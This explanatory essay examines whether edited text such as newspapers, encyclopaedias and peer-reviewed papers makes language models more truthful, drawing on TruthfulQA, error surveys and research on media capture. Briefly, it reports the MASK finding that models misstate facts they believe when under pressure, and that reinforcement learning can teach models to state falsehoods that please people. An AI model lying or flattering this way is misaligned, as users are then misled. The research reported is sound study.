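# Does editorially gatekept text make pretrained language models more truthful?

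## The claim, and the steps it depends on

Editorial gatekeeping is the selection and checking of text before publication by an editor, reviewer or fact-checker who did not write it and is responsible for the result. Newspapers, book publishers and scientific journals practise it, while chain emails, forum threads and most social media posts appear without it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large collections of both kinds of text. Many people assume that edited text is more honest, and that a model trained on more of it will make fewer false statements. The idea also appears in research. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Truthful AI* giving more weight in training to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists, and less to less reliable content.

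The two kinds of text differ on whether coughing can stop a heart attack. *Are You Ready for a Heart Attack?* (Tobias, 2001) reprints an anonymous message, forwarded since at least 1999, in which the writer urges anyone alone with chest pain to cough hard every two seconds until help arrives. *Why 'cough CPR' doesn't work (and what to do instead)* (Armas, 2025), from the American Heart Association's news service, reports that no evidence supports the practice and that a review for the association's 2023 guidelines found no research on it. The message has some basis in a real procedure. Doctors sometimes tell a patient on a heart monitor to cough when the heartbeat suddenly becomes irregular, which can keep blood reaching the brain for a few seconds until treatment. But a heart attack is a blockage in the blood supply to the heart, which coughing doesn't clear.

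In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) put the question to the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and it generated the answer "Coughing can help stop a heart attack."

### How a model learns from text

A model's answer to such a question depends first on pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. In this stage, the model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Next-word prediction is a decades-old task, as Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain for non-specialists in *Language Models*. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

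Suppose a training set holds 100 passages that raise the coughing question. Seventy go on to answer yes and 30 no, and nothing else in the passages tells the two groups apart. The loss depends on how well the model predicts the text, regardless of whether the text is true, so it is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the person running the model always takes the most probable token, as Lin and colleagues did in their main test, the model gives the false answer "yes" every time, even though only 70 per cent of the passages do.

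In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) treat this frequency account as the classic view and propose an alternative, in which a model uses style and context to infer what kind of source it is imitating. A question written like a cardiology leaflet might then get the leaflet's answer, even if the chain message is more common in the training text.

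Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. They train it on sample answers and often add reinforcement learning, in which people score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Evans and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning teaches truthfulness only as far as the scorers penalise falsehoods. Scorers need longer to check a claim than to decide whether they like it, so careless scoring can train a model to state falsehoods that people like.

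### What an editor is supposed to add

An editor can check a claim before it appears, and a publisher can correct it afterwards. Courts can punish some falsehoods, and readers can abandon a publication that keeps getting things wrong. The coughing message spread from the newsletter of a local chapter of Mended Hearts, an organisation of heart attack survivors, where a check might have stopped it. Tobias quotes the organisation's later admission that the piece ran "without first verifying a medical source".

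Mended Hearts retracted the article on cough CPR, according to TruthOrFiction.com's *A self-administered CPR procedure involving coughing can save you*. A Facebook version still went viral in March 2021, according to Science Feedback's *Heart attack victims shouldn't use "cough CPR" on themselves*. A retraction can replace the error on a publisher's own page, but in training text it is one more document alongside all the copies of the error.

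Only some falsehoods carry legal liability. Evans and colleagues list defamation, perjury and fraud as the areas where the law governs human truthfulness, and bad advice about coughing, for example, isn't defamation. Errors hurt a publication's reputation only if readers discover them, which happens sooner with a football score than with first aid.

The message also credited a hospital publication, by way of the chapter newsletter. It looked like checked text, but nobody had checked it, and a model in training receives only the text, with no record of whether it was checked.

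### Four steps that can fail separately

For editorial gatekeeping to make a language model more truthful, four things have to hold:

1. Edited text contains fewer falsehoods than unedited text.
2. The methods by which developers select training text really pick edited text for its accuracy.
3. A model trained on the selected text repeats fewer falsehoods.
4. The gain survives post-training.

A model learns most readily what many documents repeat. If editors tend to let the same falsehoods through, training on edited text might not make a model more truthful, even if that text is more accurate on average.

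Selecting text is a separate problem because nobody can fact-check billions of web pages. Developers commonly use a quality classifier instead, a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble text the developers chose as good. Pages that resemble that text in style or subject may or may not be more accurate. GPT-3 learned partly from filtered web text and still gave the chain message's answer.

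Accurate selection may not change what a model repeats, either. If the training text has 70 false passages on coughing and 30 true ones, a filter that removes 30 of the false passages cuts the falsehoods by more than 40 per cent, but the false answer is still the most probable because 40 false passages remain. The filter would have to remove 41 to make the true answer more probable. Edited sources also may not mention a misconception at all. Someone writing a cardiology textbook has little reason to mention coughing when explaining how to treat a heart attack, so adding the book to the training text may not change the balance of true and false passages on this question.

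Post-training, finally, can erase a gain from pretraining, or make it irrelevant by lifting models with worse training text to the same level.

### Accuracy, honesty, truthfulness and knowledge

People who call edited text "honest" often mean that it is accurate. Accuracy belongs to the text and is the share of its statements that are true. Honesty belongs to the author, who is honest if he or she states only what he or she believes. Someone who forwarded the coughing message to save a friend's life was honest and wrong. Evans and colleagues set out the corresponding properties of an AI system as three conditionals, each of which has to hold for every statement *S*:

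- Truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still say false things if its beliefs are wrong. The same is true of authors, so an editor who removes fabrications still leaves in sincere mistakes unless someone also checks the claims.

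Honesty and accuracy also differ when measured in models. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put models in situations that gave them a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact neutrally to establish what they believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues think higher honesty scores probably owe more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to pretraining. The case for edited text is that it makes a model's beliefs more accurate, which would not stop the model from lying under pressure.

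A model's truthfulness is how far its statements agree with the facts, including where a falsehood is popular. This differs from breadth of knowledge. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful but useless. Truthfulness also differs from calibration, which is the agreement between the confidence a model gives its answers and the share of them that are right. A model that gives 60 per cent confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 60 right is well calibrated, but it has made 40 false statements.

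### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built their benchmark to catch imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that the training text makes likely. For example, GPT-3 said that coughing can help stop a heart attack, probably because it had learned this from its training text. Its answer of 14812 for the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) was a different kind of error, caused by a failure to learn multiplication from that text.

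TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they included without testing them on the model. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Its answers were both truthful and informative 21 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the person.

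When Lin and colleagues tested language models in 2021 on questions that involve misconceptions, the larger models were less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues also made control questions by changing one to three words, which removed the misconception but kept the form of the question. The larger models did better on these, which is good evidence that the trend came from the misconceptions and not from odd wording.

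That trend no longer holds. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models often scored highest and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to a human baseline. Scores seemed to improve with size even among base models, but base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Post-training therefore already supplies a good part of the truthfulness that users see, and better pretraining text would have to improve on what post-training achieves.

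Developers of the strongest models appear to have stopped reporting TruthfulQA scores. The software vendor Klu looked in October 2026 and found no score for any frontier model released that year (*TruthfulQA Eval*). One reason is that models already score highly, and another is that the test is flawed. The 2025 version asks the model to choose between a true answer and a false one. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers' wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, without showing it the questions. It separated true from false answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. They also cite a small language model that other researchers trained on the answer choices alone, which reached 83 per cent.

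Most of the signal separating true answers from false ones comes from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 per cent of the false ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because "No" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. But it complicates tests of edited text, because if edited prose hedges and denies more than other prose, training on it could raise a model's score on this version without removing any misconceptions.

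Lin and colleagues judged truth in TruthfulQA by standards similar to those of scientific articles and Wikipedia, and a commenter on *Gaming TruthfulQA* said that Wikipedia made up 60 per cent of the sources for the true answers. A high score therefore means agreement with reference works, and the test would not detect a falsehood that those works share.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Surveys of errors in the press and histories of propaganda that editors let through provide evidence on whether edited text contains fewer falsehoods. Neither involves a model, so they don't test the other steps. Researchers can find out what selection methods pick by running a quality classifier over text whose origin or accuracy they already know and checking which pages it keeps.

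To find out whether a model trained on edited text repeats fewer falsehoods, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text, for instance with and without newspapers, and ask each the same questions. A higher score may still reflect broader knowledge, because edited text also adds new subjects. Questions about popular misconceptions test the claim more directly than a general quiz does.

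Testing whether the gain survives post-training requires putting both models through the same post-training and asking them the questions again. Comparisons between a base model and the assistant developers made from it are easier to find, but they measure how much post-training adds. They can't show whether better pretraining text would still have made a difference afterwards.

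## How often edited text is wrong

Researchers have counted errors in newspapers since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota mailed 1,000 news items from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them and asked what the papers had got wrong. Most later surveys use the same method, asking news sources (the people a story quotes or describes) to identify errors. Sources usually know details such as the spelling of their names and what happened at meetings they attended.

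Charnley got 591 items back, and the sources had found errors in 46 per cent of them. Jonathan Stray, a journalist who reviewed this research, reprints a table of eight such surveys, the last from 2005. Across the surveys, between 41 and 61 per cent of stories contained an error, and the average ranged from 0.77 to 1.52 errors per story.

The 61 per cent figure comes from Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the largest of the eight. The researchers sent sources 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers and got 3,287 back. *Mistaken Nation* (Farhi, 2012) dates the fieldwork to 2002 and 2003. The 61 per cent covers two kinds of complaint. Objective errors are mistakes of fact, such as a wrong name, number or date, and sources found at least one in 48 per cent of the stories. Subjective errors are matters of judgement, such as leaving out something the source thought essential or making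 too much of the event.

According to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007), the researchers clipped every signed local story from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400 from each newspaper, leaving out sports, columns, reviews and editorials. They mailed each story to the first person in it who had first-hand knowledge of the event. They waited until they had all 400 before mailing any, because reporters who heard about the survey might have started taking more care.

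*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the survey with regional newspapers in those two countries and compared the results with Maier's.

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Stories sent out | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stories returned | 3,287 (68%) | 504 (50%) | 154 (15%) |
| Stories with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
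| Stories with a subjective error | 46.5% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Average seriousness of factual errors (1 = minor, 7 = major) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Porlezza and colleagues treat the Italian figures as exploratory because so few Italian sources replied. The Swiss figures are firmer, and the kinds of error were much the same as in the United States. The most common factual errors in both countries were misquotations (21 per cent of American stories and 27 per cent of Swiss ones) and wrong headlines (15 and 27 per cent). Wrong ages and addresses were the rarest. Sources complained even more often that stories left out essential information, a subjective error they found in 28 per cent of American stories and more than a third of Swiss ones.

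### Few errors lead to a correction

Maier checked how often ten daily newspapers corrected their published errors. Sources had marked objective errors in 1,220 of their stories. The newspapers printed corrections for 23 of these, just under 2 per cent, as Maier reports in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2 per cent of its flawed stories, according to Slate.

Editors often didn't know about the errors, because only about one in ten of the sources who found a mistake told the newspaper. Many of the others thought the mistake too small to matter, while some doubted that a correction would do any good or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Sources said they had told the newspaper in 130 cases, but these complaints led to only four corrections (3 per cent).

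The number of corrections a newspaper prints is a poor measure of its accuracy. *The New York Times* printed about one a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. A Slate columnist thought this showed greater rigour, since the newspaper had begun asking readers to report errors by email and on a free phone line. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy on mistakes, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. Anyone choosing training text by counting corrections might well reject the more careful publications.

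Nearly all the printed corrections also reached the newspapers' electronic archives, so a model trained on those archives could learn from the corrections. The other 98 per cent of flawed stories are archived without a correction. Poynter (2007) points out that other writers find old stories in databases and reuse them in blogs and research, which spreads the errors.

### Whether the sources are right

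These figures assume that the source is right and the newspaper wrong. Tillinghast (1982) tested this assumption in *Newspaper Errors*. He sent stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California, to their main sources and got 270 back. The sources found errors in 47 per cent, close to what other surveys had found. He then showed the complaints to the 47 reporters who had written the stories and asked for their views.

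The reporters disputed 78 per cent of the 200 complaints about the body of a story. They conceded 46 per cent of the objective errors but only 5 per cent of the subjective ones. They admitted about 44 errors in 270 stories, so at most 16 per cent of the stories contained an error that both sides accepted.

In a companion paper, *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (1982), Tillinghast lists some of the complaints. One newspaper had reported a loss of $2.5 million as $250,000, and the reporter agreed that this was wrong. Another complaint came from a source who objected that the newspaper had called his store a shop. A judge accepted that a story about a ruling on fireworks was factually accurate and quoted the judge correctly, but complained that it made the judge seem insensitive to the risk of fire. Counting complaints like the judge's as errors overstates how much of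 the text is false.

Even the narrower figure for objective errors depends on how researchers classify misquotations. Tillinghast moved them to the subjective group because most of the complaints turned out to be about judgement. Maier counted them as objective, and they were the most common factual error on his list. His figure of 48 per cent would probably be lower under Tillinghast's classification.

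Reporters have their own reasons to deny mistakes. Those over 35 conceded 40 per cent of the complaints and younger ones only 14 per cent, which led Tillinghast to suspect that there were more errors than reporters would admit. Porlezza and colleagues report on an Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves instead of relying on reporters or sources. The researchers found at least one error in 29 of the items, or 54 per cent, so the surveys' rough figure of half doesn't seem to come only from oversensitive sources.

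The method can also miss falsehoods, because sources will rarely report their own. If a police spokesman misleads a reporter who then quotes him accurately, the spokesman has no reason to mark the story as wrong. Government officials were the largest group of sources in the American survey, at 37 per cent. When sources chose from a list of possible causes of error, they selected misinformation from the source for only about 1 per cent of flawed stories. The surveys therefore measure how faithfully newspapers report what people tell them much better than they measure whether those people told the truth.

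### From errors per story to errors per claim

For a model that learns from edited text, the share of individual claims that are false matters more than the share of stories that contain an error. A story with one wrong age counts as flawed however many other facts it gets right, so half of all stories can contain an error even if most of their claims are true.

The figures from Maier's study of corrections allow a rough estimate. The sample had 3,600 stories and about 69 per cent of the sources replied, which gives some 2,480 checked stories. The sources found 2,615 factual errors in them, or about 1.05 per story. To turn this into a rate per claim, divide it by the number of checkable claims in a story:

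errors per claim = errors per story ÷ claims per story

If an average story makes 50 checkable claims, such as names, titles, dates, places, amounts and statements about who did what, the error rate is 1.05 ÷ 50, or 2.1 per cent. The figure of 50 is an assumption, and the rate would be 5.3 per cent with 20 claims and 0.5 per cent with 200. A report from WNYC Studios puts the number of facts in a story in the hundreds.

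The lower number of claims may be fairer, because sources can judge only what they know about. Someone who spoke at a council meeting can check the quotation and the result of the vote, but perhaps not the history of the building being discussed. If a source can check only 20 of the 50 claims, the 1.05 errors all come from those 20, and the other 30 are untested. But if only 46 per cent of the objective complaints are justified, as the San Jose reporters maintained, the error rate falls by more than half.

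Small error rates per claim add up quickly over a story. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of stories with at least one error among *n* claims is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 50 and *p* = 1.4 per cent, 51 per cent of stories would contain an error even though 98.6 per cent of claims were true. The estimate of *p* from Maier's data is higher, at 2.1 per cent, because errors cluster, and the flawed stories averaged just over two each.

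Most of the errors were also minor. A wrong job title in a story about a school board is a false statement, but it has little to do with popular misconceptions like the one about coughing and heart attacks. Such mistakes differ from one story to the next, which affects how much a model learns from them.

Science stories may contain more errors than general news. Tillinghast cites earlier surveys in which specialised stories, such as those about science, had between 2.2 and 6.2 errors each, compared with 0.75 to 1.5 for general news. Between 9 and 31 per cent of the specialised stories were free of error. In San Jose he found the reverse, with errors in 32 per cent of specialised stories and 63 per cent of general ones, but most of his specialised stories were about education and transport. An average for local news is therefore a poor guide to how accurately newspapers report medicine.

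### Wikipedia and Britannica

To find out whether edited text is more accurate than other text, researchers have to check both in the same way. The newspaper surveys cover only the press, so they don't make this comparison. The best-known comparison, published by the journal *Nature* in December 2005, checked science articles from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which employs editors and commissions experts.

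Nature's news staff chose 50 subjects and sent the articles from the Wikipedia and Britannica websites to an expert on each, without saying which was which. The experts looked for factual errors, important omissions and misleading statements, and the journalists counted these. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts reported 162 problems in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

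The pair of articles on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev contributed a good deal to the gap. A historian who had written a book on him found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article and 8 in Britannica's. Wikipedia had 32 per cent more errors than Britannica overall, and 24 per cent more when this pair is excluded.

Britannica's publisher rejected the study three months later. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), it objected that Nature had given some reviewers only part of an article and then counted missing material as an omission. The lipids reviewer, for example, saw only a 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article. Another reviewer received passages from two articles, joined by a clause that Britannica attributed to Nature's editors. Some of the reviewed text came from a yearbook and an encyclopaedia for students. The publisher also complained that Nature hadn't checked its reviewers' claims. One reviewer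 had marked the correct spelling of the Italian town Crotone as an error.

Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. It replied that it had shortened articles from both encyclopaedias to make their lengths comparable, and that Britannica's own website had supplied the yearbook and student texts for those subjects. It accepted that some of the reviewers' criticisms might be wrong. But the reviewers didn't know whose article they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both encyclopaedias alike. Nature added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half the points raised against it.

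Nature's answer is convincing on whether the reviewers favoured Wikipedia, but weaker on the size of the difference, because unjustified complaints can make it look proportionally smaller even when both encyclopaedias receive the same number. If 40 of the complaints against each were wrong, the totals would be 122 and 83, and Wikipedia would have 47 per cent more errors than Britannica instead of 32. Using excerpts may also have distorted the comparison, because cutting a long article creates omissions that readers would not find in the original. If Britannica's articles lost more in the cutting, the study exaggerated Britannica's faults.

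The error counts for both encyclopaedias also depend on the subject and the reviewer. In *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, Reagle found that subjects with many errors in one encyclopaedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.574). Some subjects may be harder to write about, or some experts may be stricter. Either way, Nature was right to compare articles on the same subjects, because using different subjects for each encyclopaedia would have been misleading.

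Later comparisons disagree. In *Comparison of Wikipedia and Other Encyclopedias for Accuracy, Breadth, and Depth in Historical Articles*, Rector (2008) checked nine history articles and put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80 per cent, against 95 to 96 per cent for Britannica and two other reference works. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Quality of Wikipedia Entries Compared to Popular Online Encyclopaedias*, Casebourne, Davies and colleagues (2012) asked academics to compare a small set of articles in English, Spanish and Arabic, and Wikipedia did better than its competitors on accuracy. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, commissioned that study. Both samples are too small to settle the matter, and Wikipedia grew and changed between the two studies.

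Wikipedia is also unusual among texts without editorial gatekeeping, because other users can correct an article, argue about it and ask for references after it appears. Nature's result suggests that checking by volunteers after publication can come fairly close to checking by professionals beforehand, at least for science. It doesn't suggest that forum threads or forwarded emails, most of which get neither kind of check, are nearly as accurate as an encyclopaedia.

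### Errors planted in scientific papers

Peer review, in which a journal asks other researchers to assess a paper before accepting it, is one of the strictest forms of editorial gatekeeping. It is also easier to test than newspaper editing, because a journal can deliberately put errors into a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many errors they notice.

*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) describes an experiment at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers didn't help them find more, and neither did asking reviewers to sign their reports.

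Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helps, in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a training course, self-teaching materials or no training. They sent each reviewer three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. Training made little difference to how many errors the reviewers found. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

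A single reviewer therefore caught between a quarter and a third of the important errors. Journals usually use more than one reviewer. If each independently has a 29 per cent chance of noticing an error (2.58 out of 9), two will catch 1 − 0.71², or about half, and three will catch 64 per cent. In practice they will probably catch fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, the error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

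These experiments come closer than the newspaper surveys to measuring how well checking works, because the researchers know which errors they planted. But most of those errors were flaws in how a study was designed, analysed or interpreted. A newspaper fact-checker who rings someone to confirm a date has an easier job and may catch a larger share of errors. Finding a flaw also doesn't keep it out of the literature. The authors have to correct it or the journal has to reject the paper, and the authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere.

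### What editing itself changes

The error rate of a published newspaper doesn't show how much its editors improved its accuracy. If 2 per cent of the claims in its stories are false, the editors might have halved the error rate from 4 per cent in the reporters' drafts, or the drafts might already have been at 2 per cent. Measuring the effect of editing requires counting errors in the same text before and after it is edited, but the surveys of sources examined only what the newspapers printed.

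Editors can also introduce errors, which would offset some of the benefit of editing. Tillinghast notes that reporters don't normally write the headlines, and wrong headlines were among the most frequent factual errors in both the American and Swiss surveys. When Tillinghast asked what typically causes errors, 51 per cent of the reporters said that editors change the wording too much, and 22 per cent of the editors agreed. Yet for the specific errors they admitted, the reporters mostly blamed their own carelessness and ruled out their editors as a cause.

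The comparison between countries hints that a second reader helps. At least two full-time editors traditionally check a story at an American newspaper, whereas European reporters tend to read each other's work. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Swiss newspapers had factual errors in 60 per cent of stories and American ones in 48. Porlezza told Poynter (2012) that most European newsrooms have no second layer of editing and that layoffs had removed their professional proofreaders. But the Swiss sources rated the errors as less serious, so they may just have reported small mistakes that American sources let pass.

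Maier is more confident in Nieman Reports, where he says research shows that errors fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newspapers hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes. Only the second practice depends on editorial gatekeeping, since a careful blogger can recheck every sentence without an editor.

Publishers also choose who writes for them. A newspaper hires people who phone witnesses, and Britannica commissions specialists, so their drafts may be more accurate than a chain email even before editing. Someone selecting training text benefits from that accuracy whether it comes from the author or the editor, but the publisher's name doesn't prove that anyone checked the text, because some newspapers have put both edited and unedited stories on their websites. Maier describes a survey of 155 American newspapers by his colleague John Russial,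 published in 2009, in which only half always copyedited the stories they put online, and a quarter of the larger newspapers never did.

A later check doesn't always catch what an earlier one missed. *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era* (Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes a German study of how newspapers handled reports from news agencies, which supply the same stories to many newspapers. About 90 per cent of the agency news was correct. The newspapers didn't correct the errors in the rest, and those errors multiplied as the newspapers reprinted them.

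## When editors pass on the same falsehood

Editors check text for the faults they have to answer for. Readers may punish inaccuracy, but a political party may punish disloyalty, and a government censor may punish any mention of a famine. When many publications answer to the same party or depend on the same officials, their editors can let the same falsehood through, and readers may mistake the agreement for confirmation. American newspapers passed on the same falsehoods about a bribery scandal in 1872, the Soviet famine in 1933, and Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003.

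### Newspapers that answered to a party

In 1870 most American newspapers openly supported a political party. Parties funded some of them directly and rewarded others with government printing contracts or jobs such as postmaster. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) measures how this changed over the next fifty years.

They first collected the declared affiliation of daily newspapers in 152 large cities. In 1870, 11 per cent called themselves independent, compared with 62 per cent in 1920. Excluding papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat" lowers the 1920 figure to 40 per cent. Independent newspapers' share of circulation rose from 26 to 73 per cent.

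A newspaper can call itself independent and still take sides, so the economists also looked at wording. They counted the newspaper pages that contained "slander", a word editors used to dismiss accusations, and divided by the number containing the neutral word "January". The ratio fell from about one in twelve in the 1850s to one in thirty by the 1920s. The measure is rough because the scanned newspapers came mostly from small towns.

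Their most direct evidence comes from two scandals fifty years apart. For each scandal, they read every article in 17 newspapers from the weeks when the story broke and when it came to a head. They recorded which established facts each newspaper reported, how soon it reported them, and how often the opening paragraphs used "lie" or a synonym.

The earlier scandal involved Crédit Mobilier, the company that built the Union Pacific Railroad. On 4 September 1872, during a presidential election campaign, the New York Sun published a letter listing politicians to whom Congressman Oakes Ames had sold the company's shares. All but one were Republicans who supported President Grant. Of the eight pro-Grant newspapers in the sample, four only alluded to the letter that month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The pro-Grant newspapers used "lie" or a synonym 1.6 times per article,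 compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant newspapers. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin's first report included the subheading "The Whole Thing Proven to be False". The House of Representatives later censured Ames.

In April 1922 the Wall Street News reported that the government had leased a naval oil reserve at Teapot Dome, Wyoming, to an oil company. The interior secretary, who had approved the lease, had taken loans from oilmen, and a court eventually convicted him of accepting a bribe. By then news writing had become so factual that Gentzkow and colleagues found almost no uses of the word "lie". But Republican newspapers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three others reported only one of the eight facts on the economists' list. These newspapers no longer printed false denials, but they still kept damaging news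 from their readers. Both scandals hurt Republicans, so the economists couldn't test whether Democratic newspapers did the same, though they guess so.

They argue that the change happened because suppressing news became too expensive. Suppose a damaging story would attract *C* extra readers, each worth *a* in advertising, and that printing a copy costs *c*. Leaving the story out costs the owner *C*(*a* − *c*), so the owner suppresses it only if protecting the party is worth more than that, whether in bribes or in personal satisfaction. If 10,000 extra readers would bring in a cent each after costs, a politician can suppress the story with a bribe of more than $100. With 100,000 extra readers, the bribe would have to exceed $1,000.

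The real price of newsprint fell from 25 cents a pound in 1870 to 5 cents in 1910, and daily circulation across the country rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. Independent newspapers had a larger share of circulation in larger cities, as the theory predicts. The economists estimate that population growth accounts for about a third of the rise in that share. They attribute much of the rest to cheaper production and more advertising, but they couldn't separate the effects of these causes.

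### When a government can afford to silence the press

A government that wants to hide a scandal usually has to silence more than one newspaper. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, work out when it can afford to. They call the result media capture, and their model has five steps:

1. All *n* news outlets in a country hold proof of something that would cost the government the next election. They can print it or suppress it, but they can't invent news.
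2. An outlet that prints the story alone earns *a* from the extra audience. If *m* outlets print it, each earns *a*/*m*.
3. Staying in office is worth *r* to the government. To give an outlet one dollar of benefit, the government has to spend *τ* dollars, because bribery is risky and favours such as helpful regulation are wasteful.
4. One report is enough to inform every voter, so the government gains nothing by silencing only some outlets. It pays all of them or none.
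5. Each outlet therefore knows that if it refuses, it will have the story to itself and earn *a*. It won't accept less, so its silence costs the government *τa*.

Silencing the whole press costs *nτa*, and the government pays only if this is no more than *r*. If *r* is 100, *a* is 10 and *τ* is 2, each outlet costs 20 to silence, so the government can afford to silence at most five. With a sixth outlet the bill would be 120, so the government pays nobody and all six print the story. Competition helps because each outlet demands the 10 it could earn by printing the story alone, even though five outlets that all printed it would earn only 2 each.

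Besley and Prat expect the cost *τ* to be lowest for state-owned outlets and highest for private ones with many shareholders. Across 88 countries, they found that leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market and 5.2 years elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect.

Governments can also reward silence with access. Giving an exclusive interview takes a politician almost no effort, and an outlet will keep quiet in return if the interview is worth more to it than breaking the story. Competition also makes this harder, because an interview loses its value when every other outlet gets one.

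In another version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigations. The government then pays only the outlets that find evidence, so those that investigate most are the ones at risk of capture. If that is right, choosing training text by a publisher's reputation for reporting does little to keep out text from captured outlets.

Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues (2014), in *Do Newspapers Serve the State?*, tested whether American state governments influenced the press between 1869 and 1928. They checked whether Democratic newspapers gained circulation when Democrats took over a state, including after very close elections. They found no effect, and could rule out a cumulative gain of more than 2.2 percentage points. The exception was the South after the Civil War, where advertisers were scarce and Republican governments had supported friendly newspapers. When Democrats regained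 power there, Democratic newspapers' share of circulation rose by about 10 percentage points.

This fits the idea that a strong market protects newspapers from the government. However, the study mainly measured which newspapers survived and how well they sold. Its measures of content were coarse, so it could have missed subtler influence on what the newspapers printed.

The capture model also assumes that outlets already have proof and only decide whether to print it, but the Moscow correspondents of 1933 and the Washington reporters of 2002 had to decide what to believe.

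### Walter Duranty and the Soviet famine

In March 1933 the British journalist Gareth Jones returned from the Soviet Union and reported that people there were dying of hunger. He had walked through villages near Kharkov, in Ukraine. The famine of 1932 and 1933 killed several million people in Ukraine alone, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Revoking Stalin's Pulitzer* (2003).

On 31 March *The New York Times* printed a reply by its Moscow correspondent, Walter Duranty. A page on a website about Jones, *Gareth called a liar in New York Times by their Stalin's Apologist*, quotes it. Duranty dismissed the news as "a big scare story" and wrote that there was "no actual starvation", only "widespread mortality from diseases due to malnutrition". Readers had reason to trust him, because he had won the Pulitzer Prize a year earlier and the selection committee had called his dispatches "excellent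 examples of the best type of foreign correspondence".

Correspondents in Moscow had to satisfy both Soviet censors, who answered to a government that was hiding the famine, and editors in New York, who answered to their readers but were thousands of miles from the villages. Some of these editors criticised Duranty's reporting as tendentious, according to the *New York Times Statement About 1932 Pulitzer Prize Awarded to Walter Duranty*, but the newspaper kept him as a correspondent until 1941.

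Other Moscow correspondents also contradicted Jones. One of them, Eugene Lyons, later explained why in an account quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Gareth Jones*. Their home offices were asking about the famine just as the Soviet authorities were preparing to try a group of British engineers. The correspondents needed the censors' goodwill to cover the trial, so they denied Jones's report in "roundabout phrases that damned Jones a liar".

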